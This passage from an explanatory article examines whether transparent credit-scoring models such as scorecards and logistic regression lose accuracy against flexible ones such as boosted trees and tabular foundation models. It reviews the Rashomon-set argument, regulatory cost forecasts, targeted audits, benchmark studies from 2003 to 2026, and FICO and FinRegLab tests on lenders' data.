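A published gap also depends on who built the models. Hand quotes the statistician Bruce Hoadley's "ping-pong theorem": if Hoadley's team revealed its best model's performance, Leo Breiman could beat it with random forests, which combine many decision trees. If Breiman then revealed his result, the team could beat him with a segmented scorecard, which uses separate cards for different groups of borrowers.

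### Many good models, and the role of noise

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further than Hand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning. She worked on a team predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

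A comparison on fixed data would miss this benefit. But a team could also train a flexible model on the corrected data, so the example shows that readability can raise T(t) but doesn't show that it closes the gap. Rudin's claim is about the performance cost, and she accepts that transparent models can take more expertise, analysts' time and computing power to build.

She explains why accurate transparent models might be common by pointing out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a given class that satisfies:

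error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

Here θ is the loss of performance that the user is willing to ignore. A larger set of good models is more likely to include a simple one. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1,000 are good and 526, chosen at random, are simple. The chance that none of the simple models is good is about 0.5%. If only 100 models were good, 5,156 would have to be simple for the chance to be the same.

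Real simple models are not a random sample, as Semenova and her co-authors acknowledge. In practice, their argument holds only if simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. The rural lender was using a scorecard with separate points for income type and loan type. No scorecard of that kind can closely approximate the complex model, but a decision tree with two questions can, and it is easy to read.

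The apparent cost of transparency also depends on the error measure. A model that predicts repayment for all of the rural lender's borrowers is wrong 8% of the time, and the best possible model has the same error rate because no group of borrowers has a default risk above 12%. However, the best model ranks borrowers by risk more accurately, with an AUC of 0.64 compared with 0.50. A lender that needs to rank borrowers therefore cannot conclude that the transparency cost is small just because many models have similar error rates.

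Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why Rashomon sets are so often large for data about people. By noise they mean randomness in the outcome, such as whether a borrower happens to lose a job. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 26% and the variance of its errors roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19.
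2. With more variance, a complex model that fits the training data well is more likely to do badly on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one, and an even simpler model may be among them.

When researchers added noise to the outcomes in four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. In 19 datasets, simpler model classes had a higher proportion of good models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, states more explicitly that the trade-off disappears if there is enough noise and the simple models can represent the complex ones well enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an exception, in which a complicated rule determines the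 outcome without any noise.

Noise matters less as samples grow. The 2023 paper's bound limits how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error, and the bound's noise term depends on the variance divided by the number of cases. If both the variance and the number of borrowers double, the noise term stays the same. Lending outcomes are noisy, but large lenders have millions of them.

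Rudin's claim is also hard to refute, because a team that fails to find an accurate transparent model may not have looked hard enough. The strongest evidence against it would be a lasting accuracy gap between opaque and transparent models on noisy tabular data after a thorough search, ideally with an algorithm that can prove it has found the best model of its type. Rudin suggested requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. These reports would show how often a gap remains in real use.

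### Learning, innovation and forecasts of regulatory cost

The development cost could shrink even if the performance gap did not. People who repeat a task get faster and automate parts of it, which economists call learning by doing. FICO's scorecards took about twenty times as much labour to build as its machine learning score, so the potential saving is large. Poretschkin and Naeven's algorithm-built scorecard, which matched their hand-built one on AUC, suggests that software can already do some of this work.

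Regulation might speed this up. The business economist Michael Porter proposed in 1991 that environmental rules prompt innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying, although other economists dispute this. In related evidence, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared the costs regulators forecast before 25 rules took effect with later measurements. Most of the rules covered pollution and workplace safety. They counted a forecast as accurate if the measured cost fell within the forecast's margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

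| Forecast of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction achieved | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Forecasts of total cost were too high much more often than too low, partly because of unforeseen innovation. Regulators had assumed that power plants' pollution-control equipment would remove 80 to 85% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke, but it typically removed about 95%. When officials first estimated the cost of phasing out the coolant CFC-12, no company had a commercial way to make the chemical that later replaced it in most new American car air conditioners.

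But total cost was also lower than forecast when a rule achieved less than planned. Industry spent far less than expected on controls for coke ovens, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Cost per unit is the better guide, and here the US environmental and workplace safety agencies overestimated about as often as they underestimated. The pattern was clearest for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, where regulators overestimated the cost of seven out of eight. In the journal version of the study, Harrington and colleagues (2000) say unexpected innovation was an important reason some forecasts of unit cost were too high, especially for incentive-based rules.

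Incentive rules reward any method that reduces pollution cheaply. The US requirement that lenders give accurate reasons for refusing credit is similar in that it lets them choose their method. A rule that allowed only scorecards would leave much less room for innovation. The innovation that regulators expect may also never happen. They expected lead smelters to adopt new technology, but companies relied on respirators instead, and lead levels in the air of their plants stayed very high.

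A transparency cost that turns out lower than forecast has not necessarily fallen over time, because the forecast may have been wrong from the start. To show that learning shrinks these costs, researchers would have to repeatedly measure the effort needed for the same task, such as the hours it takes to build a scorecard that comes within 1 AUC point of the best flexible model. If those hours stayed level for a decade, that would be evidence against learning. A drop caused only by lenders lowering their standards would not show learning either.

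### What a constraint gives up

The simplest argument for a lasting cost is mathematical. A sufficiently flexible method could produce any scorecard, so its best model must be at least as good as the best scorecard. With unlimited data, C(t) therefore cannot be negative, but it can be zero, and we cannot tell from this argument whether it will rise or fall. With limited data, the measured cost can be negative, because a restriction such as a monotonic constraint can stop a model from fitting noise.

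Larger samples weaken that protection. Suppose the rural lender had only 50 borrowers in each of its four cells. The difference between a 12% and a 4% default rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, so an analyst might reasonably dismiss the difference as chance. With 1,000 borrowers in each cell, the standard error is 1.2 points and the pattern is easy to detect. A flexible model can then learn it without a developer's help.

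More inputs have a similar effect. A scorecard with 20 characteristics has 190 pairs for the developer to check, while a credit file with 518 variables has 133,903. Gradient boosting searches for useful combinations automatically, although some transparent methods now do this too. Researchers can test the argument by training both kinds of model on increasingly large samples of the same borrowers and then adding new inputs. If the gap between the models does not widen, the flexible model is gaining no more from the extra data than the transparent one.

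### Simple models or targeted audits

Even if the performance gap lasts, regulators could avoid it without giving up oversight. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses a regulator who cannot take in the whole of a complex model and who wants something slightly different from a credit score than the lender does, such as smaller differences between racial groups. The regulator can either allow only models simple enough to read in full, or allow any model and control a short summary of it.

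In their version of such an audit, the regulator picks five variables and runs a regression to see how the lender's scores depend on them. It then sets the values those five weights must have. The lender adjusts its scores to match and keeps everything else its model has learned.

The audit gives the regulator a better result when the following holds:

unexplained part of (lender's ideal score − regulator's ideal score) < unexplained part of (regulator's ideal score)

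"Unexplained" means the average squared error left after a regression on the few variables the regulator can inspect. Suppose a lender and a regulator disagree only about home-equity credit lines, which are a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a recession. Auditing that one variable resolves the disagreement, whereas a score based on one variable would throw away most of the information about risk. The comparison reverses if the disagreement is spread over hundreds of variables and a handful are enough to predict default.

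In some cases the regulator does not need to restrict the model at all. A hospital's mix of patients may differ from the mix a vendor used to train its software. If the same symptoms imply the same risk in both places, a flexible model trained on enough data will be accurate for both. A simple model fits some kinds of patients less well than others, so the version that works best for the vendor's patients may not work well for the hospital's.

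Blattner and her co-authors tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The flexible model was XGBoost with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. The approval gap below is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants when the lender accepts anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

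| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Five variables, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Boosted, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The general audit used the variables that best predict repayment, and the targeted audit used those that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority. The targeted audit almost eliminated the approval gap but raised the error by 10%. Limiting the lender to five variables raised the error by at least 18% and left a larger approval gap.

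A second test, about recessions, had more mixed results. The three economists assumed that a group of recently rejected applicants would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. In bad times, the boosted model with a targeted audit had an error of 0.156, lower than the 0.175 of the regulator's preferred five-variable model. In good times, the boosted model's error was 0.125, higher than the 0.104 of the five-variable model a lender would choose for itself.

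These results probably exaggerate what lenders lose by using scorecards. A linear regression on five variables is much cruder than a scorecard with 20 carefully binned characteristics, so some of the measured loss comes from leaving out information that a transparent model could have used. The audit also addresses only the regulator's concerns, and the lender would still have to work out accurate reasons for each rejection. A fairer test would use a full scorecard. If it matched the audited boosted model on both error and approval gap, lenders would have little to gain from the more complex system.

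## Public credit scoring benchmarks from 2003 to 2026

Since 2003, four studies have compared logistic regression with flexible models on loan datasets, many of them public. Bart Baesens, a credit risk researcher at KU Leuven, is an author of all four, and several colleagues worked on more than one. In the 2003 study, logistic regression did nearly as well as the best methods. In the 2026 study, its average AUC was 3.5 points below the best boosted trees and 5 points below a new kind of neural network. These results give no sign that the gap is closing. But the studies used different data and measures, and their logistic regressions were cruder than a lender's scorecard.

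### Simple methods and ensembles, 2003 to 2015

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Baesens, Van Gestel and colleagues, 2003) tested 17 methods on eight data sets, some from large banks in the UK and the Benelux countries. Neural networks did very well, as did a version of the support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary between good and bad borrowers. But logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, the 1936 method in Hand's comparison, also performed "very well for credit scoring".

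None of the 17 methods combined many models into one. Stefan Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues updated the benchmark in 2015. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* compared 41 methods, including random forests, boosted trees and ensembles that mix different kinds of model. The eight data sets held between 690 and 150,000 loans. The largest, Give Me Some Credit, is the public file used for the earlier worked scorecard. The researchers repeatedly split each data set in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 41 on six measures.

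| Method | Average rank on AUC | Average rank on Brier score | Average rank on all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble | 7.7 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| Random forest | 14.7 | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| Neural network | 16.2 | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| Support vector machine | 20.5 | 31.8 | 23.2 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so it reflects calibration as well as ranking. Logistic regression was almost level with random forests on this measure. It also ranked above gradient boosting on all six measures combined, so this evidence gave a lender in 2015 little reason to switch to boosted trees. The two most elaborate methods, which used a different combination of models for each applicant, did much worse than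 logistic regression.

To estimate what better predictions are worth, Lessmann and colleagues added up the cost of two kinds of mistake:

Error cost = share of good applicants rejected + k × share of bad applicants accepted

Here k is the ratio of the cost of a bad loan to the cost of losing a good customer, and it was set to 25 values from 2 to 50. On average, error costs were 3.4% lower with the neural network than with logistic regression, 5.7% lower with the random forest and 4.8% lower with the best ensemble. The best ensemble was the most accurate model, but its error costs were higher than the random forest's once k reached about 11.

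Suppose a scorecard rejects 30% of good applicants and accepts 20% of bad ones, and k is 10. The error cost is 0.30 + 10 × 0.20 = 2.30. A 5.7% reduction brings it to 2.17, which is the same as accepting 18.7% of bad applicants instead of 20%. That could be worth a lot to a large lender. But the formula assumes equal numbers of good and bad applicants and leaves out interest income, so a 5.7% cut in error costs does not mean a 5.7% rise in profit.

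This article reports ranks and cost reductions, with the AUCs in an online appendix. It does not contain the gain of 3 to 5 AUC points over logistic regression that some later papers attribute to it. Readers cannot calculate AUC differences from the ranks, because 41 methods are ranked 1 to 41 whether the best leads the worst by 20 points or by one.

The study's statistical tests also overstate the evidence. Lessmann and colleagues found logistic regression significantly less accurate than the neural network, the random forest and the best ensemble. Their overall test statistic was 216, but with four methods and eight data sets it cannot exceed 24, so they must have counted several results from the same data set as separate evidence. Results from the same borrowers tend to agree, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published p-values suggest.

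### XGBoost and deep networks in 2021

By 2021, lenders could also use XGBoost, and deep neural networks had transformed image and speech recognition. Gunnarsson and colleagues tested both on ten data sets, again with 690 to 150,000 loans. Among the ten methods tested, XGBoost had the best average rank on AUC, 2.4, and the highest AUC on five data sets. Random forests ranked 2.9 on average and logistic regression 4.1.

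They plotted the AUCs without listing the values, but one of their tests indicates the rough size of the gap. It estimates the probability that one method is better than another by more than a preset margin, which for AUC was 0.01, or one point.

| Measure | Margin | XGBoost better | Practically equal | Logistic regression better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.01 | 58% | 40% | under 1% |
| Ranking of lower-risk applicants | 0.01 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
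| Brier score | 0.0025 | 38% | 47% | 16% |
| Expected maximum profit | 0.001 | 27% | 66% | 8% |

The second row covers only applicants with a predicted default risk of up to 40%, because a lender would reject the riskiest ones under any model. XGBoost's advantage over logistic regression was clearest there and weakest on profit, where the two methods were probably equivalent. An ordinary significance test on the same AUC ranks, with each data set counted once, showed no significant difference between them (p = 0.078).

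The gap also varied between data sets. On a file of 5,960 home-equity loans, XGBoost, the random forest and a neural network all far outperformed logistic regression. Gunnarsson and colleagues thought logistic regression might have missed nonlinear effects or interactions. They suggested that a lender who needs a readable model could use a flexible one to find such patterns, then add them to the readable model. The flexible model would then help to raise T(t), the performance of the best transparent model.

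Deep networks brought no benefit. There was a 96% probability that a network with three hidden layers was practically equal on AUC to one with a single layer, and five layers were probably worse than one. Deep networks also took far more work to tune. The researchers tried 2,016 combinations of settings for the five-layer network, 108 for XGBoost and one for logistic regression. They suggested that most credit data sets are too small for deep learning to help.

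### Tabular foundation models in 2026

A newer kind of neural network gets around the shortage of loans by learning from other tables first. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, works like this:

1. Its developers generate millions of artificial tables, each with its own randomly drawn rule linking the inputs to an outcome.
2. They give the network part of a table with the outcomes filled in, have it predict the missing ones, and adjust its weights to reduce the errors.
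3. A lender gives the finished network its own past loans, including which borrowers defaulted, together with the new applicants.
4. The network returns a default probability for each applicant. Its weights stay the same, and the lender does no training or tuning.

In theory, the prediction approximates an average over all the rules that could have produced the lender's data, with more weight on those that fit the data better. Suppose only two rules were possible and equally likely at the start. One gives an applicant a 5% risk of default and the other 20%. If the lender's past loans are three times as likely under the first rule, the prediction is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%. Predictions will be worse if real borrowers follow patterns unlike any in the artificial tables.

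In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), Baesens, Goethals and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 data sets, two of them private. The data sets ranged from 1,000 to 532,428 loans, with default rates from 6.7% to 40%. They divided each data set into five parts and tested on each part in turn. The table shows averages over all 14 data sets. CatBoost is another version of gradient boosting.

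| Model | AUC | Points above logistic regression | KS | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7147 | | 0.333 | 0.1439 |
| XGBoost | 0.7253 | 1.1 | 0.361 | 0.1346 |
| Random forest | 0.7385 | 2.4 | 0.375 | 0.1358 |
| CatBoost | 0.7496 | 3.5 | 0.398 | 0.1333 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.7644 | 5.0 | 0.428 | 0.1251 |

Logistic regression ranked 27th out of 33 on AUC. It put about 29 of every 100 pairs of one good and one bad borrower in the wrong order, compared with 25 for CatBoost and 24 for TabPFN-3. It achieved 86% of CatBoost's improvement over guessing and 81% of TabPFN-3's, near the low end of the shares that Hand's linear method achieved on error rates in other fields.

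TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 data sets and than CatBoost on 13. The same kind of test that Gunnarsson and colleagues used gives an 87% probability that TabPFN-3 beats logistic regression by more than one point. The evidence that CatBoost beats logistic regression is weaker. Its average lead was 3.5 points, but a significance test on the ranks found no significant difference between the two.

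The estimated cost of transparency depends heavily on which flexible models a study includes. XGBoost, the winner in 2021, came 24th in the 2026 study, behind CatBoost and LightGBM, which use the same basic technique. Tuning may be part of the reason, since the 2026 study tried 20 combinations of settings for each tunable method on each split of the data, while the 2021 study tried 108 for XGBoost. If XGBoost had been the only flexible model tested in 2026, the estimated cost would have been 1 point instead of 3.5 or 5.

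The study also shows how quickly flexible models have improved. The first TabPFN, from 2023, had an AUC of 0.703, lower than logistic regression's. TabPFNv2, from 2025, reached 0.740, and TabPFN-3, from 2026, reached 0.764. Because all three ran on the same 14 data sets, this is better evidence that F(t) has risen than any comparison between studies. Part of the improvement comes from capacity. The first version could handle only about 1,000 rows, a fraction of most lenders' data, while TabPFN-3 can handle a million.

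TabPFN-3 learned only from artificial tables, so it cannot have memorised these loans, but its developers may have made design choices that happen to suit well-known public data sets. Lessmann, Seow and colleagues raised a similar concern in an earlier draft of the 2015 article. They noted that most credit scoring studies relied on the same two small data sets, from Australia and Germany, and that researchers might design new methods to do well on them.

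A model that needs no training could also change how long development takes. FICO's scorecards took 800 hours to build, while a lender could get predictions from TabPFN-3 without fitting anything. But Baesens and colleagues point out that the lender may have to pay licence fees, run expensive hardware and depend on an outside supplier. The lender would also have to validate both the network and the set of past loans it gives the network, because changing either changes the predictions. They ask whether the explanations for individual predictions would stay the same when the set of loans changes, which matters to lenders that must give rejected applicants accurate reasons.

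The gap was larger when the same researchers used seven other data sets to predict what share of a defaulted loan the lender would lose. Linear regression explained 34% of the variation, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%. Many lenders recover either almost all of a loan or almost none, and a single straight-line formula fits that pattern badly. Specialists therefore often use models with several stages, so plain linear regression is a weak stand-in for what they would build.

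### Sample size and rare defaults

As argued earlier, a flexible model needs enough cases to tell real patterns from noise. Baesens and colleagues ran two experiments relevant to this argument, both with models at their default settings. In one, they cut nine of the larger data sets to sizes between 100 and 30,000 loans. In the other, they kept six of those nine at close to full size and removed defaulters until the default rate had fallen from 15% to 0.25%.

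| Test | Logistic regression (AUC) | CatBoost (AUC) | TabPFN-3 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans in each data set | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Large data sets, 15% default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| Large data sets, 0.25% default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

With 750 loans, CatBoost led logistic regression by 0.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. On the large data sets with a 15% default rate, it led by 5.4 points. The two rows cover slightly different data sets, so size alone does not explain the wider lead, but the result fits the prediction that boosted trees gain more from extra data than logistic regression does.

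When defaults became very rare, CatBoost's lead disappeared. One of the six data sets covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. At a 15% default rate it contains about 4,100 defaulters, but at 0.25% only about 60. Boosted trees divide those 60 among many small groups, while logistic regression uses all of them to estimate one weight per input. Between the two default rates, CatBoost's score fell 8.7 points and logistic regression's only 2.7, which left logistic regression slightly ahead. This reversal is uncertain, because each test at the lower rate had only about 12 defaulters and the study's smoothed chart does not show it.

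Removing defaulters at random also does not create a realistic low-risk portfolio, because people who default on a safe type of loan may do so for different reasons from other defaulters. With that caveat, a lender with few loans or few defaults would have given up almost nothing by choosing logistic regression over boosted trees.

TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, led logistic regression by 2.7 AUC points with 750 loans and by 2.9 points at the lowest default rate. Its lead over CatBoost was also largest in these cases. With 30,000 loans, that lead had narrowed from 2.3 points to 0.9 (an AUC of 0.763 against 0.754). A small lender that could once choose a transparent model and lose almost no accuracy may now lose more, because the network uses patterns learned from other tables that the lender's own data cannot supply.

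### Predicting the average default rate

Logistic regression was better, however, at predicting the overall default rate. Averaged over the 14 data sets, the actual rate was only 0.08 percentage points higher than it had predicted. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every data set, by 1.42 points on average, while CatBoost predicted too many, by 1.27 points. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, an underestimate of 1.42 points means 142 more defaults than the lender expected.

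Logistic regression got this result because the standard fitting method makes the average predicted probability equal the actual default rate in the training data. The two then stay close for new borrowers from the same population. But its predictions for individual borrowers were less accurate overall than TabPFN-3's, as measured by the Brier score.

A lender that uses the probabilities to set interest rates or calculate capital must correct them if their average is too high or too low, for example by multiplying everyone's predicted odds of default by the same number. The correction is less reliable where defaults are rare, because the default rate is harder to estimate precisely. With 60 defaulters, its standard error is about 13% of its value.

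### Comparing the gap across studies

| Study | Data sets | Methods | Best performers | Gap between logistic regression and the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baesens and colleagues, 2003 | 8 | 17 | Neural networks, support vector machines | Small; logistic regression did "very well" |
| Lessmann and colleagues, 2015 | 8 | 41 | Ensembles of different models | Average rank 19.3 against 8.8 |
| Gunnarsson and colleagues, 2021 | 10 | 10 | XGBoost | 58% chance that it exceeds 1 AUC point |
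| Baesens and colleagues, 2026 | 14 | 33 | TabPFN-3 | 5.0 AUC points |

The figures in the last column can't be read as a trend. Ranks depend on which methods are compared, so logistic regression would move up if researchers added more weak ones. The most comparable figures are for the probability that the best method beats logistic regression by more than one AUC point, which was 58% in 2021 and 87% in 2026. But these come from different collections of loans, and the gap between the best method and logistic regression varies between data sets.

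Three datasets, including Give Me Some Credit, appear in each of the last three studies. Running the best method from each study on those three datasets, with the same splits and the same tuning effort, would separate progress in methods from changes in the data.

T(t) also stays almost the same across all four studies. They all test logistic regression, and some add single decision trees, which are readable if small but did much worse in 2015 and 2021. None of the last three studies includes a modern additive model with a readable curve for each input. The benchmarks can therefore show flexible models increasingly outperforming logistic regression, but not whether better transparent models have kept up.

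Their logistic regressions are also simpler than the scorecards lenders use. Software fitted them automatically, and the last three studies used raw numerical inputs instead of grouping them into bins. A scorecard with bins can take off many points for the first late payment and fewer for later ones, but a logistic regression that uses the raw number of late payments has to take off the same amount for each. Boosted trees can learn such uneven effects without binning, so part of their measured lead is accuracy that a scorecard would also have gained through binning. The researchers also filled in missing numbers with averages instead of giving them a separate bin.

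One of the 14 data sets in the 2026 study has 2,986 inputs. When a data set had more than 99, the automatic approach of Baesens and colleagues first compressed them into at most 99 new inputs, each a weighted mixture of the originals. An applicant or a loan officer could not read a logistic regression built on such mixtures. A scorecard developer would instead choose perhaps 20 of the original characteristics and check each by hand.

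Lessmann and colleagues counted automation in favour of flexible models because it meant that lenders could get better predictions without much expertise. This is a fair argument about development cost, but it is weaker evidence of how much predictive performance lenders lose by using logistic regression, since an expert's work would probably improve the logistic regression more than the boosted trees.

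The tests may also favour flexible models by ignoring changes over time. The last three studies split each data set at random, so the models predicted outcomes for borrowers from the same period as their training data. Hand expected a flexible model's lead to shrink on later loans, and Lessmann and colleagues accepted that laboratory comparisons like theirs might overstate the advantage of advanced methods.

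## Comparisons on lenders' own data

The public benchmarks compare flexible models with a logistic regression that no scorecard developer has refined. Tests on real credit files can be fairer, because some use scorecards that professionals built. These tests also show how the performance gap affects approvals, profits and the capital a bank must hold.

The two main US tests produced different results. In FICO's 2018 test, replacing its scorecards with flexible models raised KS by less than 2%. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) reported a 6.6% gain over a logistic regression they had built themselves. Part of the difference probably comes from how much work each team put into its transparent model.

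### FICO's test of its own scorecards

FICO rebuilt FICO Score 9, then its latest score, once with neural networks and once with gradient boosted trees. It used the same millions of credit files and hundreds of candidate variables as for the original score, so only the modelling method differed. The new models could learn any pattern, even one that would be hard to justify to a borrower. Fahner (2018), in *Combining Machine Learning with Domain Expertise for FICO® Score Development*, calls such models "unfettered".

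The gain in KS stayed between 1% and 2% for car loans, mortgages and credit cards, and for existing accounts as well as new applications. FICO says the gain was small because its developers had studied credit bureau records for more than 25 years and had built separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers. Separate scorecards can capture interactions that a single scorecard misses, as they could for the rural lender.

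FICO spent about 800 hours building scorecards that came this close to the machine learning score, which took about 40. This 20-to-1 ratio covers only the last stage of development. The analyst who built the machine learning model started with hundreds of variables that FICO already had, and the 40 hours don't include designing them. A lender starting from raw records would have to create variables for either kind of model, which would bring the ratio down.

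FICO says the extra labour is easy to justify, partly because it can spread 800 hours of work over a score that thousands of lenders use. For new markets and unfamiliar data, it uses machine learning to estimate quickly how well a score could perform. It also automates the tedious parts of building its scores with machine learning, but maintains that a new FICO Score still needs major human guidance. If these tools save much time, the ratio in a repeat of the 2018 test should be well below 20 to 1.

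### Boosted trees on credit bureau records

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, published Zhao and Cochran's study in July 2025. The study used the records of 424,546 people who had opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. About 2.3% defaulted within a year, usually by falling at least 90 days behind. Zhao and Cochran trained their models on accounts from nine of the twelve months and tested them on the other three.

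The logistic regression model consisted of five regressions, each for people with a different kind of credit history, such as a past bankruptcy or a long record without problems. The flexible model was XGBoost, with 1,414 trees of up to seven levels. With credit bureau data alone, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8653 and XGBoost had 0.8831.

| Way of stating the gap | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
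| Difference in AUC | 0.8831 − 0.8653 | 1.8 points |
| Gain relative to the regression's AUC | 0.0178 ÷ 0.8653 | 2.1% |
| Share of the distance to perfect ranking | 0.0178 ÷ 0.1347 | 13.2% |
| Difference in Gini | 0.7662 − 0.7306 | 3.6 points |
| Gain relative to the regression's Gini | 0.0356 ÷ 0.7306 | 4.9% |
| Difference in KS | 0.6157 − 0.5777 | 3.8 points |
| Gain relative to the regression's KS | 0.0380 ÷ 0.5777 | 6.6% |

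Zhao and Cochran summarize the gain as "about 2%", which is the second line of the table. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, logistic regression put 135 in the wrong order and XGBoost 117. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because both models scored the same people and the test sample contained 2,468 defaulters, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.005.

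FICO reported its gain in KS, so its result should be compared with the last two lines. If FICO's "less than 2%" is relative and its scorecards also had a KS of about 0.58, its gain was less than 1.2 points, under a third of Zhao and Cochran's 3.8. If FICO meant percentage points, its gain was at most about half of theirs.

The researchers also tested a conventional credit score that lenders can buy ready-made. On its own, the score had an AUC of 0.8662, slightly higher than that of the regressions that used detailed bureau records. The score's developers had used older data, while the regressions were trained on accounts opened in almost the same months as the test accounts, an advantage that Zhao and Cochran acknowledge. The regressions still did no better, which suggests that a professional team could have built a stronger transparent model from the same records. XGBoost was 1.7 points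 ahead of the commercial score, but it had the same timing advantage.

XGBoost's lead over logistic regression almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the bureau records with the commercial score and added data from people's bank accounts. The AUCs were then 0.8723 for XGBoost and 0.8704 for logistic regression. A lender that combines a purchased credit score with its own information about applicants may therefore lose very little by using logistic regression.

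### The gap in loan approvals

Zhao and Cochran estimated the effect on approvals by simulating lenders that accept anyone whose predicted default risk is below a cut-off. They regard a cut-off of 3% as typical of mainstream lenders and 7% as typical of subprime lenders. They weighted the results to match the credit scores of people opening accounts across the United States.

| Cut-off | Approved by logistic regression | Approved by XGBoost | Share of defaulters approved, logistic regression | Share of defaulters approved, XGBoost |
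|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

At the 3% cut-off, the boosted model approved 2.5 percentage points more applicants, but fewer who later defaulted. Zhao and Cochran estimate that an increase of this size would mean about two million more credit card accounts a year in the United States. That is an upper limit because some lenders already use machine learning.

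The increase in approvals fades at higher cut-offs because a more accurate model spreads its predictions more widely. Suppose a weak model gives 1,000 applicants the same 4% risk, while a better one correctly gives half of them a 2% risk and half a 6% risk. A lender that switches to the better model approves 500 more people if its cut-off is 3%, but 500 fewer if its cut-off is 5%. Subprime lenders would therefore gain from a flexible model mainly through fewer defaults.

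The effect also depends on an applicant's credit history. In the table below, a recent problem means a payment at least 60 days late in the past six months or a more serious event, such as a bankruptcy, in the past two years.

| Credit history | Approved by logistic regression (3% cut-off) | Approved by XGBoost (3% cut-off) | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent problem | 8.5% | 13.1% | 2.8 points |
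| Older problem | 48.2% | 54.6% | 4.0 points |
| No problem | 90.8% | 90.7% | 2.3 points |

Approvals rose by more than half among people with recent problems, while the share of defaulters in that group who got credit rose only from 1.4% to 1.6%. People with older problems gained even more in percentage points. Approvals hardly changed for the two-thirds of the sample with clean records. The average gap can therefore be small even when the gap is large for people whom a mainstream lender would usually turn down.

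Approval rates at this cut-off rose by 3.5 points for Black and Hispanic applicants and 2.5 points for white applicants, so the approval gap narrowed slightly. In the test by Blattner and her co-authors, a boosted model had a wider gap than a five-variable regression. Whether a flexible model widens or narrows the gap seems to depend on the simple model it replaces.

These simulations have two main weaknesses. First, the data cover only people who obtained credit from some lender, so nobody knows how applicants rejected by every lender would have behaved. This matters most for people with recent problems, the group with the largest relative gain. Second, the boosted model avoided some limits that a real lender would face. Zhao and Cochran gave it almost every available variable, whereas banks often use fewer. They did not impose monotonic constraints, so the model could lower someone's score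 when their record improved, and they did not run all the compliance tests that lenders usually run before using a model. Meeting these requirements could reduce the gain.

### Why the two US tests disagree

Both teams left their flexible models unconstrained, so constraints cannot explain why one gained so much more than the other. The transparent models differed more. FICO's scorecards were a commercial product refined over decades. Zhao and Cochran took their five groups from common industry practice and lacked the resources to test whether other groupings would work better. They note that developing such groupings can be "quite labor intensive". They trained each XGBoost model within a 12-hour limit.

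They also deliberately left out binning and weights of evidence, the core of a traditional scorecard. Binning ignores differences between people in the same bin, and they considered their sample too small to lose that information, so they adjusted the shape of individual inputs by hand instead. They accept that binning might work better with much more data, which FICO had.

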